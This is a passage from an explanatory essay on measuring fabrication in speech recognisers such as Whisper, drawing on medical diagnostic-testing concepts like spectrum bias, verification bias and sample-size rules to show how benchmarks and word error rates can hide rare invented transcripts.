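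Researchers can also test whether accuracy changes with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In about a third of them, prevalence was associated with sensitivity or specificity to a statistically significant degree. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence, so two studies whose prevalence differs by 20 points might differ by 2 to 10 points in specificity. A much larger 2023 analysis of 6,909 studies found that sensitivity tends to rise with prevalence.

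When a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, prevalence itself is unlikely to be the cause, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have the condition and specificity only in people who don't. A difference in prevalence is more likely a sign that the groups differ in other ways. A hospital that sees more cases of a disease also tends to see more advanced ones, and its patients without the disease often have a similar condition.

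It is hard to predict whether a change in patients will raise or lower a particular test's error rate. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients seeking care for the first time and in patients whom a doctor had referred to a specialist. All seven of the signs and symptoms had higher estimated sensitivity before referral, even though the disease is usually more pronounced after referral and so should be easier to detect. Across the 13 tests, the difference in sensitivity ranged from 22 percentage points lower before referral, for ultrasound of the sinuses, to 30 points higher, for coughing fits as a sign of whooping cough. Many of the estimates were imprecise, and Vijfschagt and colleagues found no pattern that held for all the tests.

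Medical AI also provides a counter-example. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* reviews AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip. In eight studies with healthy controls, pooled sensitivity was 89% and specificity 93%. In four studies whose controls had other diseases, which should have been harder to tell apart from osteonecrosis, the figures were 95% and 96%. The type of controls is therefore only one of many things that affect a result. These figures don't show that difficult controls improve accuracy, because the studies tested different systems on different scans.

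### Error rate as a weighted average

Usher-Smith and colleagues work through an imaginary case in which a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection. One study of the test compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Another study tested people in the general population. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection. For 1,000 of them, the two studies imply:

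| | Study of clinic patients | Study of the general population |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Infections found, of 100 | 97 | 72 |
| False alarms among the other 900 | 27 | 72 |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 78% | 50% |

The answers in the two columns differ even though the doctor used the right prevalence in both. Someone who relied on the study of clinic patients would prescribe antibiotics with far more confidence than the test result justifies. Adjusting for prevalence corrects only part of the error, because the study also measured sensitivity and specificity in the wrong mix of people.

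The same arithmetic applies to any system that does better on some inputs than others. If an evaluator sorts the inputs into types, then

overall error rate = Σₖ (share of type k × error rate on type k)

where the sum runs over all the types. A developer can lower the overall rate by improving the system, which changes the error rates, or by choosing different test items, which changes the shares. The headline figure doesn't reveal which of these happened.

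If the benchmark contains every type, a user can correct for a difference in mix by putting their own shares into the formula. A hospital that knows how much of its audio is silent could do this quickly. If a type is missing from the benchmark, its error rate is unknown, and reweighting can't recover it. The types also have to be narrow enough for the error rate to be stable within each one. "Patients with cancer" was too broad a type for the CEA test because it combined small and advanced tumours.

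*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to show how a benchmark can include every kind of case but in the wrong proportions. The bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, so the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In Gans's model, the spans represent gaps between the things an AI system knows, and longer gaps mean larger errors. Users land in the long gaps more often than a simple count of gaps would suggest.

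Making the system bigger doesn't remove the discrepancy. If the supports become twice as dense, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans's argument is theoretical and assumes that users can't see where the gaps are. Someone who has learned which tasks a system handles badly can avoid them, and would meet fewer errors than the benchmark implies.

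### The cases that benchmarks leave out

Benchmark makers usually choose items for practical reasons. They need inputs that a scorer can mark as right or wrong, and choosing only those tends to leave out some of the cases that cause errors in real use.

In speech recognition, the largest filter is cutting recordings into pieces that contain speech. Zolkepli searched public audio collections for obvious fabrications by Whisper large-v3. Whisper clearly failed on 0.41% of the clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos whose makers cut the audio to fit the speech. It clearly failed on 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but was not cut to fit the speech. AudioSet also has more background noise, so the cutting may not account for the whole difference.

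Selecting recordings by quality can also change the error rate. Among collections that consist mainly of speech, Zolkepli found failures in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.05% of clips from parliamentary debates and 0.01% of clips of carefully selected read speech. He searched 8,000 clips in each collection, so the last figure represents a single clip. He counted only repeated loops and words transcribed where a voice detector found no speech, so he would have missed an invented sentence in the middle of a conversation.

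Benchmarks for question answering have a similar gap if every question has an answer. Such a test doesn't penalize a system for always giving a plausible reply, just as a test on audiobooks doesn't penalize Whisper for always writing text. The fault appears only when a user asks about a court case that doesn't exist or a fact that the document doesn't contain. To measure it, the benchmark needs questions where the correct response is to say that there is no answer.

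Labelling can also remove difficult cases. When labellers disagree about an item, the benchmark's maker may drop it because there is no agreed answer to score against. This makes the score more reliable for the remaining items, but it resembles a medical study that excludes patients with an uncertain diagnosis, the people for whom doctors most need a test. If the maker reported how many items were dropped this way, readers could at least judge how far the remaining ones differ from those in ordinary use.

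### Whisper on audio without speech

Speech-only benchmarks can't measure specificity, so several research groups have run Whisper on recordings without speech and counted how many it produced text for.

In the largest of these tests, by Barański and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the clips. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". The rate varied only moderately with the kind of sound. In a separate set of ten-second clips, it ranged from 31.4% for background noise to 48.9% for sounds whose source was unclear.

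Clip length mattered much more. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of the recordings to make clips of fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the clips at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. A benchmark using only ten-second clips would have produced less than a fifth of the rate at 30 seconds.

Published rates for the same model also differ because researchers count different things. Three groups tested large-v3 on clips from FSD50K, a collection of labelled sounds, after removing those with voices:

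| Source | Software filter on the output | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | None described | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | None described | Output with words | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Rejects a clip if the no-speech probability is high and confidence in the text is low | A clip that passes the filter | 73.6% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Rejects a clip if the no-speech probability is high | Any text that remains | 21.35% |

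The groups chose somewhat different clips, so the filter may not explain all of the differences. (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also give exactly 21.35% for Whisper's small model on this collection, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) The order of the rates still makes sense, because Aparin and colleagues' rule requires two warning signs to reject a clip, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's requires only one and so rejects more. A more aggressive filter also risks deleting real speech, and none of the four rates accounts for that.

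The choice of sounds can even change which model looks better. Aparin and colleagues report failure rates of 67.0% for Whisper's small model and 95.2% for large-v3 on city noises. The order reverses on the full FSD50K test set, with 81.9% for the small model and 75.0% for large-v3. By the formula above, if the two collections were combined, the small model would have the lower failure rate when more than about a fifth of the clips were city noises, and large-v3 would otherwise. Each ranking is correct for its own test set, so a buyer would need to know which sounds are common in their own recordings.

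An experiment by Barański and colleagues comes closest to showing directly what speech-only benchmarks hide. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added stretches of other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They then flagged transcripts that contained a repeated loop or a phrase from their list of common fabrications. The speech was the same each time:

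| Length of each added sound | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

Whisper would have had a perfect score on the original recordings. With noise added, 21.1% of transcripts were flagged on average. Adding silence instead had a similar effect, with an average of 17.1% flagged. Part of the increase may come from how the software splits recordings longer than 30 seconds.

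The formula gives a rough idea of what these rates could mean for a user. Suppose that 15% of the clips in some application contain no speech and that Whisper writes text for 40.3% of them, as in Barański and colleagues' large test. Suppose also that it invents text in 1.2% of the clips with speech, the share of transcripts in which Koenecke and colleagues confirmed a fabrication. The overall rate is then

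0.15 × 40.3% + 0.85 × 1.2% ≈ 7.1%

About 86% of the clips with fabrications would contain no speech. A benchmark that left out clips without speech would report a fabrication rate of 1.2%, and people who relied on it would encounter fabrications six times as often as they expected.

The 7% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product, because nobody measured the 15% and the two error rates come from different recordings, software versions and definitions of a fabrication. The overall rate would be about 3% if the silent clips had the same error rate as Barański and colleagues' ten-second clips, and about 10% if they had the same error rate as the 30-second clips. The calculation mainly shows which quantities a developer would have to measure.

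A developer can also change the mix of inputs that reaches the model. Barański and colleagues used a separate voice detector, SileroVAD, to remove the parts without speech before transcription. On a new set of speech recordings with added sounds, the share of flagged transcripts fell from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. With a good detector, Whisper receives audio much closer to that in a speech benchmark, so the benchmark becomes a better guide to its performance. This holds only if the detector works on the user's recordings, so an evaluation should cover the detector and the model together.

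### Tests with too many hard cases

The choice of test cases can also make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. Zolkepli assembled a set of real recordings on which large-v3 had failed. The model produced words for essentially all of 4,421 recordings in the set that contained no speech. The set is useful for someone trying to repair the model, but it can't be used to estimate how often the fault occurs, because it includes only recordings on which the model failed.

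Such a set also makes comparisons between models unfair, because models have different weak points and a test built from one model's failures will contain more of that model's weak points than any other model's. On clips that Zolkepli had selected because large-v3 repeated itself in a loop, a smaller version called turbo looped only 17.2% of the time. But in another of his tests, on clips with a known number of repeated words, turbo was much more prone to runaway repetition than large-v3.

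Medical studies can also end up with too many hard cases. In the 2006 analysis of 487 studies, those that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, reported a diagnostic odds ratio about half as high (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.9). This may be because patients who almost certainly have the disease skip the test, and doctors never order it for those who almost certainly don't have it. The doubtful cases that remain would then make the test look less accurate than it would among everyone with the same symptoms.

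### Variation or bias

Some medical researchers object to the term "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller argued in 2002 that accuracy really does differ between groups of patients, so a study that finds a difference has found something true about the test. They proposed the term "spectrum effect" and asked researchers to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each group. Usher-Smith and colleagues agree, and cite an exercise test for heart disease to show how much a single figure can leave out. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

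Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, try to keep both terms. They call it an effect whenever sensitivity or specificity varies between groups, and a bias when the variation also changes what a result means for the patient. They draw the distinction using the likelihood ratio, the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. For a positive result, it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in one group, and 64% and 92% in another, has a ratio of 8 in both. It misses more cases in the second group, but a positive result is equally strong evidence in either.

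Elie and Coste applied their distinction between spectrum effects and spectrum biases to 1,781 women who had a smear test for cervical cancer. A woman's age, where the study enrolled her and her human papillomavirus test result each affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity. Age did not independently affect the likelihood ratios, so by their definition it produced a spectrum effect but not a spectrum bias.

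Mulherin and Miller's advice is sound for AI systems, and the objection to the word "bias" matters less. A low error rate on audiobooks is not biased if the developer presents it as a rate for audiobooks, but the developer or a customer introduces bias by using it for consultations or meetings. Separate rates for speech, silence, noise and music would let users weight them to match their own recordings and easily notice when a type is missing.

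Separate reporting requires enough cases of each type. Zolkepli's widely varied test has thousands of clips, but only 42 are recordings of an otherwise silent room. Large-v3 wrote words for 26 of the 42, or 61.9%, and with so few clips the true rate could plausibly be between about 47% and 75%. A developer who expects silence to be common in use would need several hundred such clips to narrow that range to a few percentage points either way.

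## Why an average score hides rare fabrications

Even a benchmark with the right mix of recordings can hide fabrications if its makers reduce every error to one number. In speech recognition that number is usually the word error rate (WER). Scoring software lines up the system's transcript with the correct one, finds the smallest set of changes that turns one into the other, and calculates

WER = (S + D + I) / N

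where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

### What the formula treats as equal

Word error rate (WER) counts every wrong word equally. If a doctor dictates a 20-word sentence, writing "a" instead of "the" gives a WER of 5%, and so does adding the name of a drug the doctor never mentioned.

Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, give examples from a system that they ran on medical speech:

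| Spoken | Transcript | WER |
|---|---|---|
| i can not rotate my neck | i can rotate my neck | 17% |
| i feel like the room is spinning | i feel like the room is empty | 14% |
| i feel lightheaded | i feel light headed | 67% |

The first transcript reverses a symptom and the second omits one. The third only adds a space, yet its word error rate is about four times that of either of the others.

The formula also gives longer fabrications more weight. Zolkepli found that a Malay version of Whisper had a WER of 60.7% on Malaysian speech. Leaving out the roughly 1% of clips in which the model repeated itself in a loop lowered the WER to 33.9%. A rare failure can therefore raise the average a lot if it produces hundreds of words, but an invented "thank you" hardly changes it.

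Scores for text summaries have a similar problem. Koudounas and colleagues note that most assessments of fabrication in generated text rely on ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. A summary that names the wrong drug but otherwise matches the human version would score only slightly lower than an exact match.

The WER of a silent clip is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero spoken words, so an evaluator who averages the WER of individual clips has to leave silent ones out. Dividing the benchmark's total errors by its total spoken words avoids this problem, but fabrications on silent clips can still have little effect on the score. Suppose a benchmark has 50,000 spoken words and 100 silent clips, and the system writes "thank you" on every silent clip. Those 200 fabricated words raise its WER by only 0.4 percentage points,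 even though it failed on every silent clip.

*AURA* (2026), a study of one method for reducing fabrications, treats only the share of non-speech clips that yield text as a direct measure of fabrication.

### How little an invented sentence adds

The recordings that Koenecke and colleagues used show how this works for clips with speech. The segments averaged 12 words for speakers with aphasia and 16 for the control group, or about 14 overall, and 1.4% of them produced a fabrication. Assume that each fabrication adds 15 words, about as many as the invented sentence about the blood-soaked stroller. The increase in WER is then

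0.014 × 15 / 14 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

For comparison, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks speech recognisers by average WER on eight English test sets. In October 2025, the top system scored 5.63%, the eighteenth 7.12%, and Whisper large-v3, in 25th place, 7.44%.

An extra 1.5 points could therefore drop a system many places in a ranking, but nobody could tell from the score what caused it. In 100 segments, or about 1,400 words, 1.5 points amounts to 21 wrong words. These could be one or two invented sentences or 21 misheard small words, about one in every five segments. If the fabrications were only two words long, they would add just 0.2 points.

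### From clips to conversations

The reports from Whisper's users already suggested that a low rate per clip can mean a high rate per recording. If each segment has the same chance p of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, the chance that a recording of n segments contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A ten-minute conversation has 60 ten-second segments. With p = 1.4%, the chance of at least one fabrication is 57%:

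| Length of recording | Segments | Chance of at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1.4% |
| 1 minute | 6 | 8% |
| 8 minutes | 48 | 49% |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 57% |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 92% |

(With the 1.2% rate for a single run, the figure for ten minutes is 52%.)

The engineer found fabrications in about half of his transcripts, which fits the figure for eight minutes if his recordings were typically about that long.

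The calculation assumes that fabrications are spread evenly across speakers, and they may not be. Suppose that one speaker in five has a rate of 7% per segment and the other four have a rate of zero. The average is still 1.4%, and ten-minute conversations still contain 0.84 fabrications on average. But only about 20% of conversations contain any, and those contain about four each. With the same average rate, any variation between speakers lowers the share of conversations affected, because more of the fabrications fall in conversations that already contain one.

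Koenecke and colleagues measured a difference between people with aphasia and the control group, but it is too small to matter here. Using each group's own rate changes the result for ten minutes by less than half a percentage point. Variation between individual speakers would matter only if it were much larger than the difference between the groups.

If an invented sentence in one 30-second window of a long recording leads Whisper to invent another in the next, fabrications will cluster and fewer recordings will contain any. But the silences in a whole conversation could raise the fabrication rate. The 57% is therefore a reasonable first guess, and replacing it would require counting fabrications in whole conversations.

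### How many clips a test needs

A small test can easily miss a rare error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with seeing no errors. That rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clips checked, with no fabrication found | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
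|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

OpenAI compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings. If someone had checked Whisper's transcripts and found no fabrications, the true rate could still have been about 11% of recordings. Twenty-five recordings may be enough for a rough estimate of WER, because each contains many words, but they are too few to rule out an error that affects one recording in ten.

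OpenAI might still have discovered the problem by counting fabrications in the 25 transcripts it already had. If the recordings had been ten minutes long and the 57% above were right, about 14 of those transcripts would have contained a fabrication.

The rule matters for developers who require a perfect result before release. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a system that must stay below seven WER ceilings, for conditions such as business meetings and noisy rooms, and must also write nothing on a fixed set of silent and noisy clips. This is a better safeguard than WER alone, but its strength depends on the number of clips. A system that passes on all 100 clips could still fabricate text on 3% of such clips in use, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clips with no fabrications.

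Detecting an error takes far fewer clips than measuring its rate. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 299 clips has a 95% chance of including at least one error. To estimate the same rate to within d, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

clips. For p = 1% and d = 0.2 percentage points, that is about 9,500. The study by Koenecke and colleagues was a little larger, and the margin of error on its 1.4% is about 0.2 points if the segments are independent.

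The 13,140 segments came from 437 people, about 30 each, and segments from the same person probably aren't independent. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of segments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.05, the segments would be equivalent to about 5,400 independent ones, and the margin would be about 0.3 points. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore learns more by sampling more speakers and taking fewer clips from each.

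### Counting fabrications separately

In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) argued that word error rate can't distinguish models that fabricate from models that don't. They proposed disturbing the input and watching how the transcripts change. Since then, several groups have published a fabrication rate alongside an average error rate.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven speech recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls and selected the clips on which the systems disagreed most. Two human annotators listened to each clip and marked any transcribed words that didn't match the audio, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 3,611 annotated clips, all containing speech.

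Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested about 20 speech recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each of more than a dozen collections. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each transcript with the correct text and judge whether the errors amounted to a fabrication.

In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for whispered speech and tested it on 1,000 clips of noise or very faint speech, for which the correct output was no text. They measured ordinary accuracy by character error rate, which applies the word error rate (WER) formula to characters and suits Chinese.

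In each of these studies, systems with similar average scores had very different fabrication rates:

| Test | System | Average error rate | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult earnings-call clips, Barański and colleagues | CrisperWhisper | 41.1% | 21.4% |
| | Parakeet | 42.9% | 33.7% |
| Conversational speech, Atwany and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | 43.4% | 6.2% |
| | SeamlessM4T large | 44.0% | 23.5% |
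| Medical dialogues, Atwany and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| | SeamlessM4T large | 44.5% | 27.4% |
| Normal speech, then noise, Xu and colleagues | Their system | 0.63% | 4.5% |
| | Seed-ASR | 0.65% | 25.2% |

In the medical dialogues, the system with the lower word error rate fabricated twice as often, so choosing by that measure would have given a clinic more fabrications.

The rates aren't comparable between studies, and none measures how often errors occur in real use. The earnings-call clips were deliberately difficult. Xu and colleagues designed the noise test themselves and had trained their system on noise, which gave it an advantage. But the system also had the lowest error rate on whispered speech, so it had not simply learned to output nothing.

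GPT-4o mini's judgements are the least certain. On a sample of mostly very poor transcripts, two people agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the model agreed with a person 60% of the time. A difference as large as 6.2% against 23.5% is unlikely to be chance, but part of it could come from GPT-4o mini if it is more lenient towards garbled words than fluent ones. Small differences mean very little. On LibriSpeech, the rate was 0.3% for Whisper large-v3, or about three clips in 1,000, and 0.1% for its smaller turbo version, or about one clip in 1,000.

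A high WER gives some warning of fabrication. Barański and colleagues tested how well several automatic scores pick out clips that annotators had marked as containing fabrications. Given one clip with a fabrication and one without, most of the scores, including WER, would be worse for the clip with the fabrication about 70% to 80% of the time. But some fabrications occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16.

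*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) examined two recognisers with designs different from Whisper's and found that fluent fabrications were rare in both under normal operation. It also shows how an automatic count can mislead, because its flag, which was based on overlap between short text sequences, also picked up brief on-topic errors and could miss a fluent change of subject.

A fabrication rate needs to be reported with an accuracy score, because a system can avoid fabricating by writing nothing. Zolkepli compared three models that all had a word error rate (WER) of 3.5% on LibriSpeech. OpenAI's large-v3 and turbo wrote words for about 97% of music clips, while a Malay version of Whisper did so for 69.7%. But the Malay version recovered only 31.3% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, a difference that could not be seen from either the WER or the fabrication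 rate.

### Weighting by severity

A fabrication rate is also an average, and it can hide how serious the fabrications are, because an invented "okay" counts the same as an invented diagnosis. In the earnings-call data, Parakeet and Canary, two recognisers from Nvidia, had almost identical rates, 33.7% and 33.6%. Most of Parakeet's fabrications were stock phrases, and the ten most common made up 83% of them. A larger share of Canary's fabrications severely changed the meaning.

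The obvious remedy is to weight each error, but people have to agree on the weights. Koudounas and colleagues use a formula for word-level errors that gives 0.5 to insertions, 0.3 to substitutions and 0.2 to deletions, because inserted words usually have the least basis in the audio. This makes sense for invented sentences, but it gives the lowest weight to dropping "not" from "i can not rotate my neck". A separate score for changes in meaning catches that error, and they publish four scores instead of combining them. They acknowledge that no set of weights can suit every use.

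*AlignDPO* (2026), a study of software that reads text aloud, uses a simpler rule. It counts an error as severe if it affects at least four content words (words other than those like "the" and "of"). Two people could apply this rule and get nearly the same count, but an invented drug name would not count as severe.

Barański and colleagues instead had GPT-4o mini grade each fabrication as minor, moderate or severe. Its grades agreed closely across five runs on each fabrication, which shows that the model is consistent, but not that a doctor or a lawyer would give the same grades. Their human annotators also agreed closely, but on the easier question of which words were fabricated.

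The weight given to severe fabrications can change which system looks better. Suppose that in 1,000 clips, system A makes ten minor fabrications and one severe one, and system B makes two severe ones. If a severe fabrication counts five times as much as a minor one, A gets 15 penalty points and B gets 10, so B is better. If it counts 20 times as much, A gets 30 and B gets 40, so A is better. If a developer publishes the number of fabrications at each severity level, with examples, a hospital and a podcast producer can each apply their own weights.

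### When an average is a fair comparison

Supporters of WER can reply that any comparison needs a common measure, and that WER is easy to compute, repeatable and doesn't depend on a language model's ratings. Srivastav and colleagues make good use of these strengths by comparing more than 60 systems on the same recordings, removing differences in punctuation and spelling in the same way for all of them, and publishing the code. Judgements of severity would be much harder to standardise across that many systems.

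There is also a theoretical argument for averages, from a model by Gans, but it requires an error measure that is proportional to harm. In the model, a user's benefit from an AI system falls in proportion to its error, and the user can't tell which outputs are bad. The user then needs to know only the average error over their own tasks, and should adopt the system if that average is below a threshold. The threshold is lower when the stakes are high or checking takes a lot of work. WER isn't proportional to harm because it counts every wrong word equally.

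For some uses those are nearly the same thing. An editor who corrects subtitles against the audio spends time on every wrong word, so WER is a reasonable guide to the work involved. It is also reasonable for comparing systems that make similar kinds of errors. Koudounas and colleagues found that their scores for different kinds of error follow WER closely when it is low, and less closely as transcripts get worse. Within the Whisper family, WER and the fabrication rate tend to fall together. On the medical dialogues that Atwany and colleagues used, the smallest model had a WER of 32.8% and a fabrication rate of 16.8%, and large-v3 had 19.2% and 4.5%.

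Comparisons between different designs or on familiar benchmarks are less reliable. Hume AI, a voice-model company, found signs that some recognisers use subtle features of the sound to identify the benchmark, so their scores overstate their general accuracy. Srivastav and colleagues themselves write that WER alone is not enough. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* still ranked models by average WER, and the only other measure it reported was speed.

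A buyer can estimate how harmful a fabrication would have to be to change the choice of system. Suppose system A has a WER of 5.6% and never fabricates, while system B has a WER of 5.0% and invents a sentence in one segment out of 100. In 100 segments of 14 words, A makes about 78 word errors and B about 70, including the invented words. B is the better choice unless the invented sentence does more additional harm than about eight ordinary errors. It might well not in a searchable podcast archive, but a single invented diagnosis in a patient's medical record easily could.

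## How the truth is checked, and which errors go uncounted

To calculate a fabrication rate, somebody has to decide which outputs contain fabrications, and mistakes in those decisions can change the rate as much as the choice of test cases. Studies of medical scans have the same weakness, and Begg and McNeil (1988) listed several ways it can distort results: researchers may confirm the diagnosis of only some patients, scans that nobody could interpret may be left out, outside information may influence the person reading a scan, and there may be no definitive test to compare the scan with.

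### Checking only the suspicious results

Men who take a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes, usually have a biopsy only if the level is high. Doctors therefore learn how many high results are false alarms, but little about how many cancers the test misses. A study has verification bias if the test result influences which patients get the reference standard (here, the biopsy) and the researchers count only those patients.

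Begg and Greenes devised the usual correction. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary cancer scan given to 500 people:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100 | 400 |
| People who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 66.7% | 12.5% |
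| Estimated cancers among everyone scanned | 67 | 50 |
| Estimated people without cancer | 33 | 350 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 of 60, or 58%. Begg and Greenes's method takes the share of cancers among the biopsied people in each column and applies it to everyone in that column, as in the last two rows. Sensitivity is then 67 of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 350 of 383, or 91%. The scan actually misses many cancers and raises few false alarms, the opposite of what the biopsied group alone suggested.

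The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. This assumption would be wrong if doctors also chose patients for biopsy by their symptoms. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a study of prostate screening, extends the method to patients who take three screening tests, any of which may influence who has a biopsy.

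The correction also becomes unreliable when researchers find few missed cases. In the example, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cancers found in 40 people with normal scans. With two cancers it would be 77%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers give a real example, a study of self-collected swabs for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Its researchers reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but finding a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 missed cases, so its estimate was much more stable. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity of 65% by only about three percentage points.

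### The count of Whisper's fabrications

To count Whisper's fabrications, Koenecke and colleagues manually reviewed only the segments that a screening program had flagged, much as doctors might biopsy only patients with a positive scan. The program flagged a segment when Whisper's two transcripts of it differed and were longer than the human one. Koenecke and colleagues describe no check of the other segments, so there are no data on those segments for Begg and Greenes's method to use.

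The 1.4% is therefore probably an undercount. The program would miss fabrications that were identical in both runs, and invented words that replaced spoken ones without making the transcript longer. The researchers also left out text in other languages, because checking it would have taken more resources. Some of that text was correct, such as a transcript of a speaker who had switched to Ukrainian. But one passage in Chinese repeated a phrase several times and ended by thanking viewers.

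The screening may also have distorted the mix of fabrications. Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" are common among Whisper's fabrications and the most likely to come out the same way twice, so the true share of fabrications that imitate video presenters could be higher than the study's 8%.

The researchers could have estimated how large the undercount might be by listening to a small random sample of the roughly 12,900 segments that the program didn't flag. If they had found one fabrication in 250 segments, that would suggest about 52 fabrications among the unflagged segments and an overall rate of 1.8%. If they had found none, the overall rate could still have been as high as about 2.6%. They did rerun 250 random segments in December 2023, but to look for new fabrications in Whisper's later output, so that sample can't be used to estimate what the screening had missed.

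The comparison with other companies' services, which produced no comparable fabrications, has a different problem because it covers only the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of such selection. Two models each solve half of all tasks, and a tester keeps only the tasks that model A solves and model B fails. Model A then scores 100% and model B scores zero, although they are equally good.

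How much the zeros mean depends on whether the services tend to fail on the same audio as Whisper. If their failures are unrelated to Whisper's, the 187 segments are no harder for them than any others. Zero fabrications in 187 segments is then compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%, above Whisper's 1.4%. If some audio is hard for every system, the zeros are stronger evidence in the services' favour. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that fabrication was at the time a problem specific to OpenAI, which goes further than this evidence allows. They could have estimated a rate for one of Google's services, because they had transcripts from running all 13,140 segments through it in April 2023.

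### When the system influences the answer key

A reference standard should not depend on the test it checks. Suppose a panel of doctors decides which patients have heart failure, and the patients' files include the result of the new blood test being evaluated. If the doctors give weight to that result, the test is partly compared with itself and will seem more accurate than it is.

The same thing can happen in speech recognition if a person makes the "correct" transcript by editing the system's draft. The editor may miss an invented sentence that fits the conversation, and the scoring program will then count it as correct. Transcripts from the web carry a similar risk, because many are the output of other speech recognisers. Radford and colleagues wrote rules to remove such transcripts from Whisper's training data, for example by looking for text entirely in capitals or without commas.

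A system can also influence the rules used to score it. Radford and colleagues looked at Whisper's output while developing OpenAI's program for removing harmless differences before errors are counted. To check that the program didn't suit Whisper too well, they compared it with one from FairSpeech, an earlier project on which Koenecke had worked. OpenAI's program gave Whisper extra help on three datasets: CallHome and Switchboard, which contain telephone calls, and WSJ, which contains many numbers.

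Radford and colleagues traced the differences to contractions and number formats, such as "$68 million" for "sixty-eight million dollars". Few readers would call these mistakes, so the program seems mostly to have removed an unfair penalty. But the size of Whisper's lead on those datasets depends partly on which program does the scoring.

The comparison does not show whether the program hides fabrications. One of its rules deletes everything in brackets or parentheses before scoring. The rule makes sense for labels such as "[laughter]", but it would also delete an invented remark in parentheses, so that error would go uncounted.

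### When the checker knows the result

A pathologist who knows that a scan looked suspicious may examine the biopsy more closely, or interpret doubtful cells as cancer. Medical researchers therefore try to blind the people who apply the reference standard by hiding the index test's result from them.

This is difficult in speech recognition because a person can't look for invented words without reading the transcript, and someone who reads a sentence while listening to unclear audio may think they hear it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking a second person to transcribe the passage without seeing the system's version. The evaluator can also easily hide which company's system produced a transcript.

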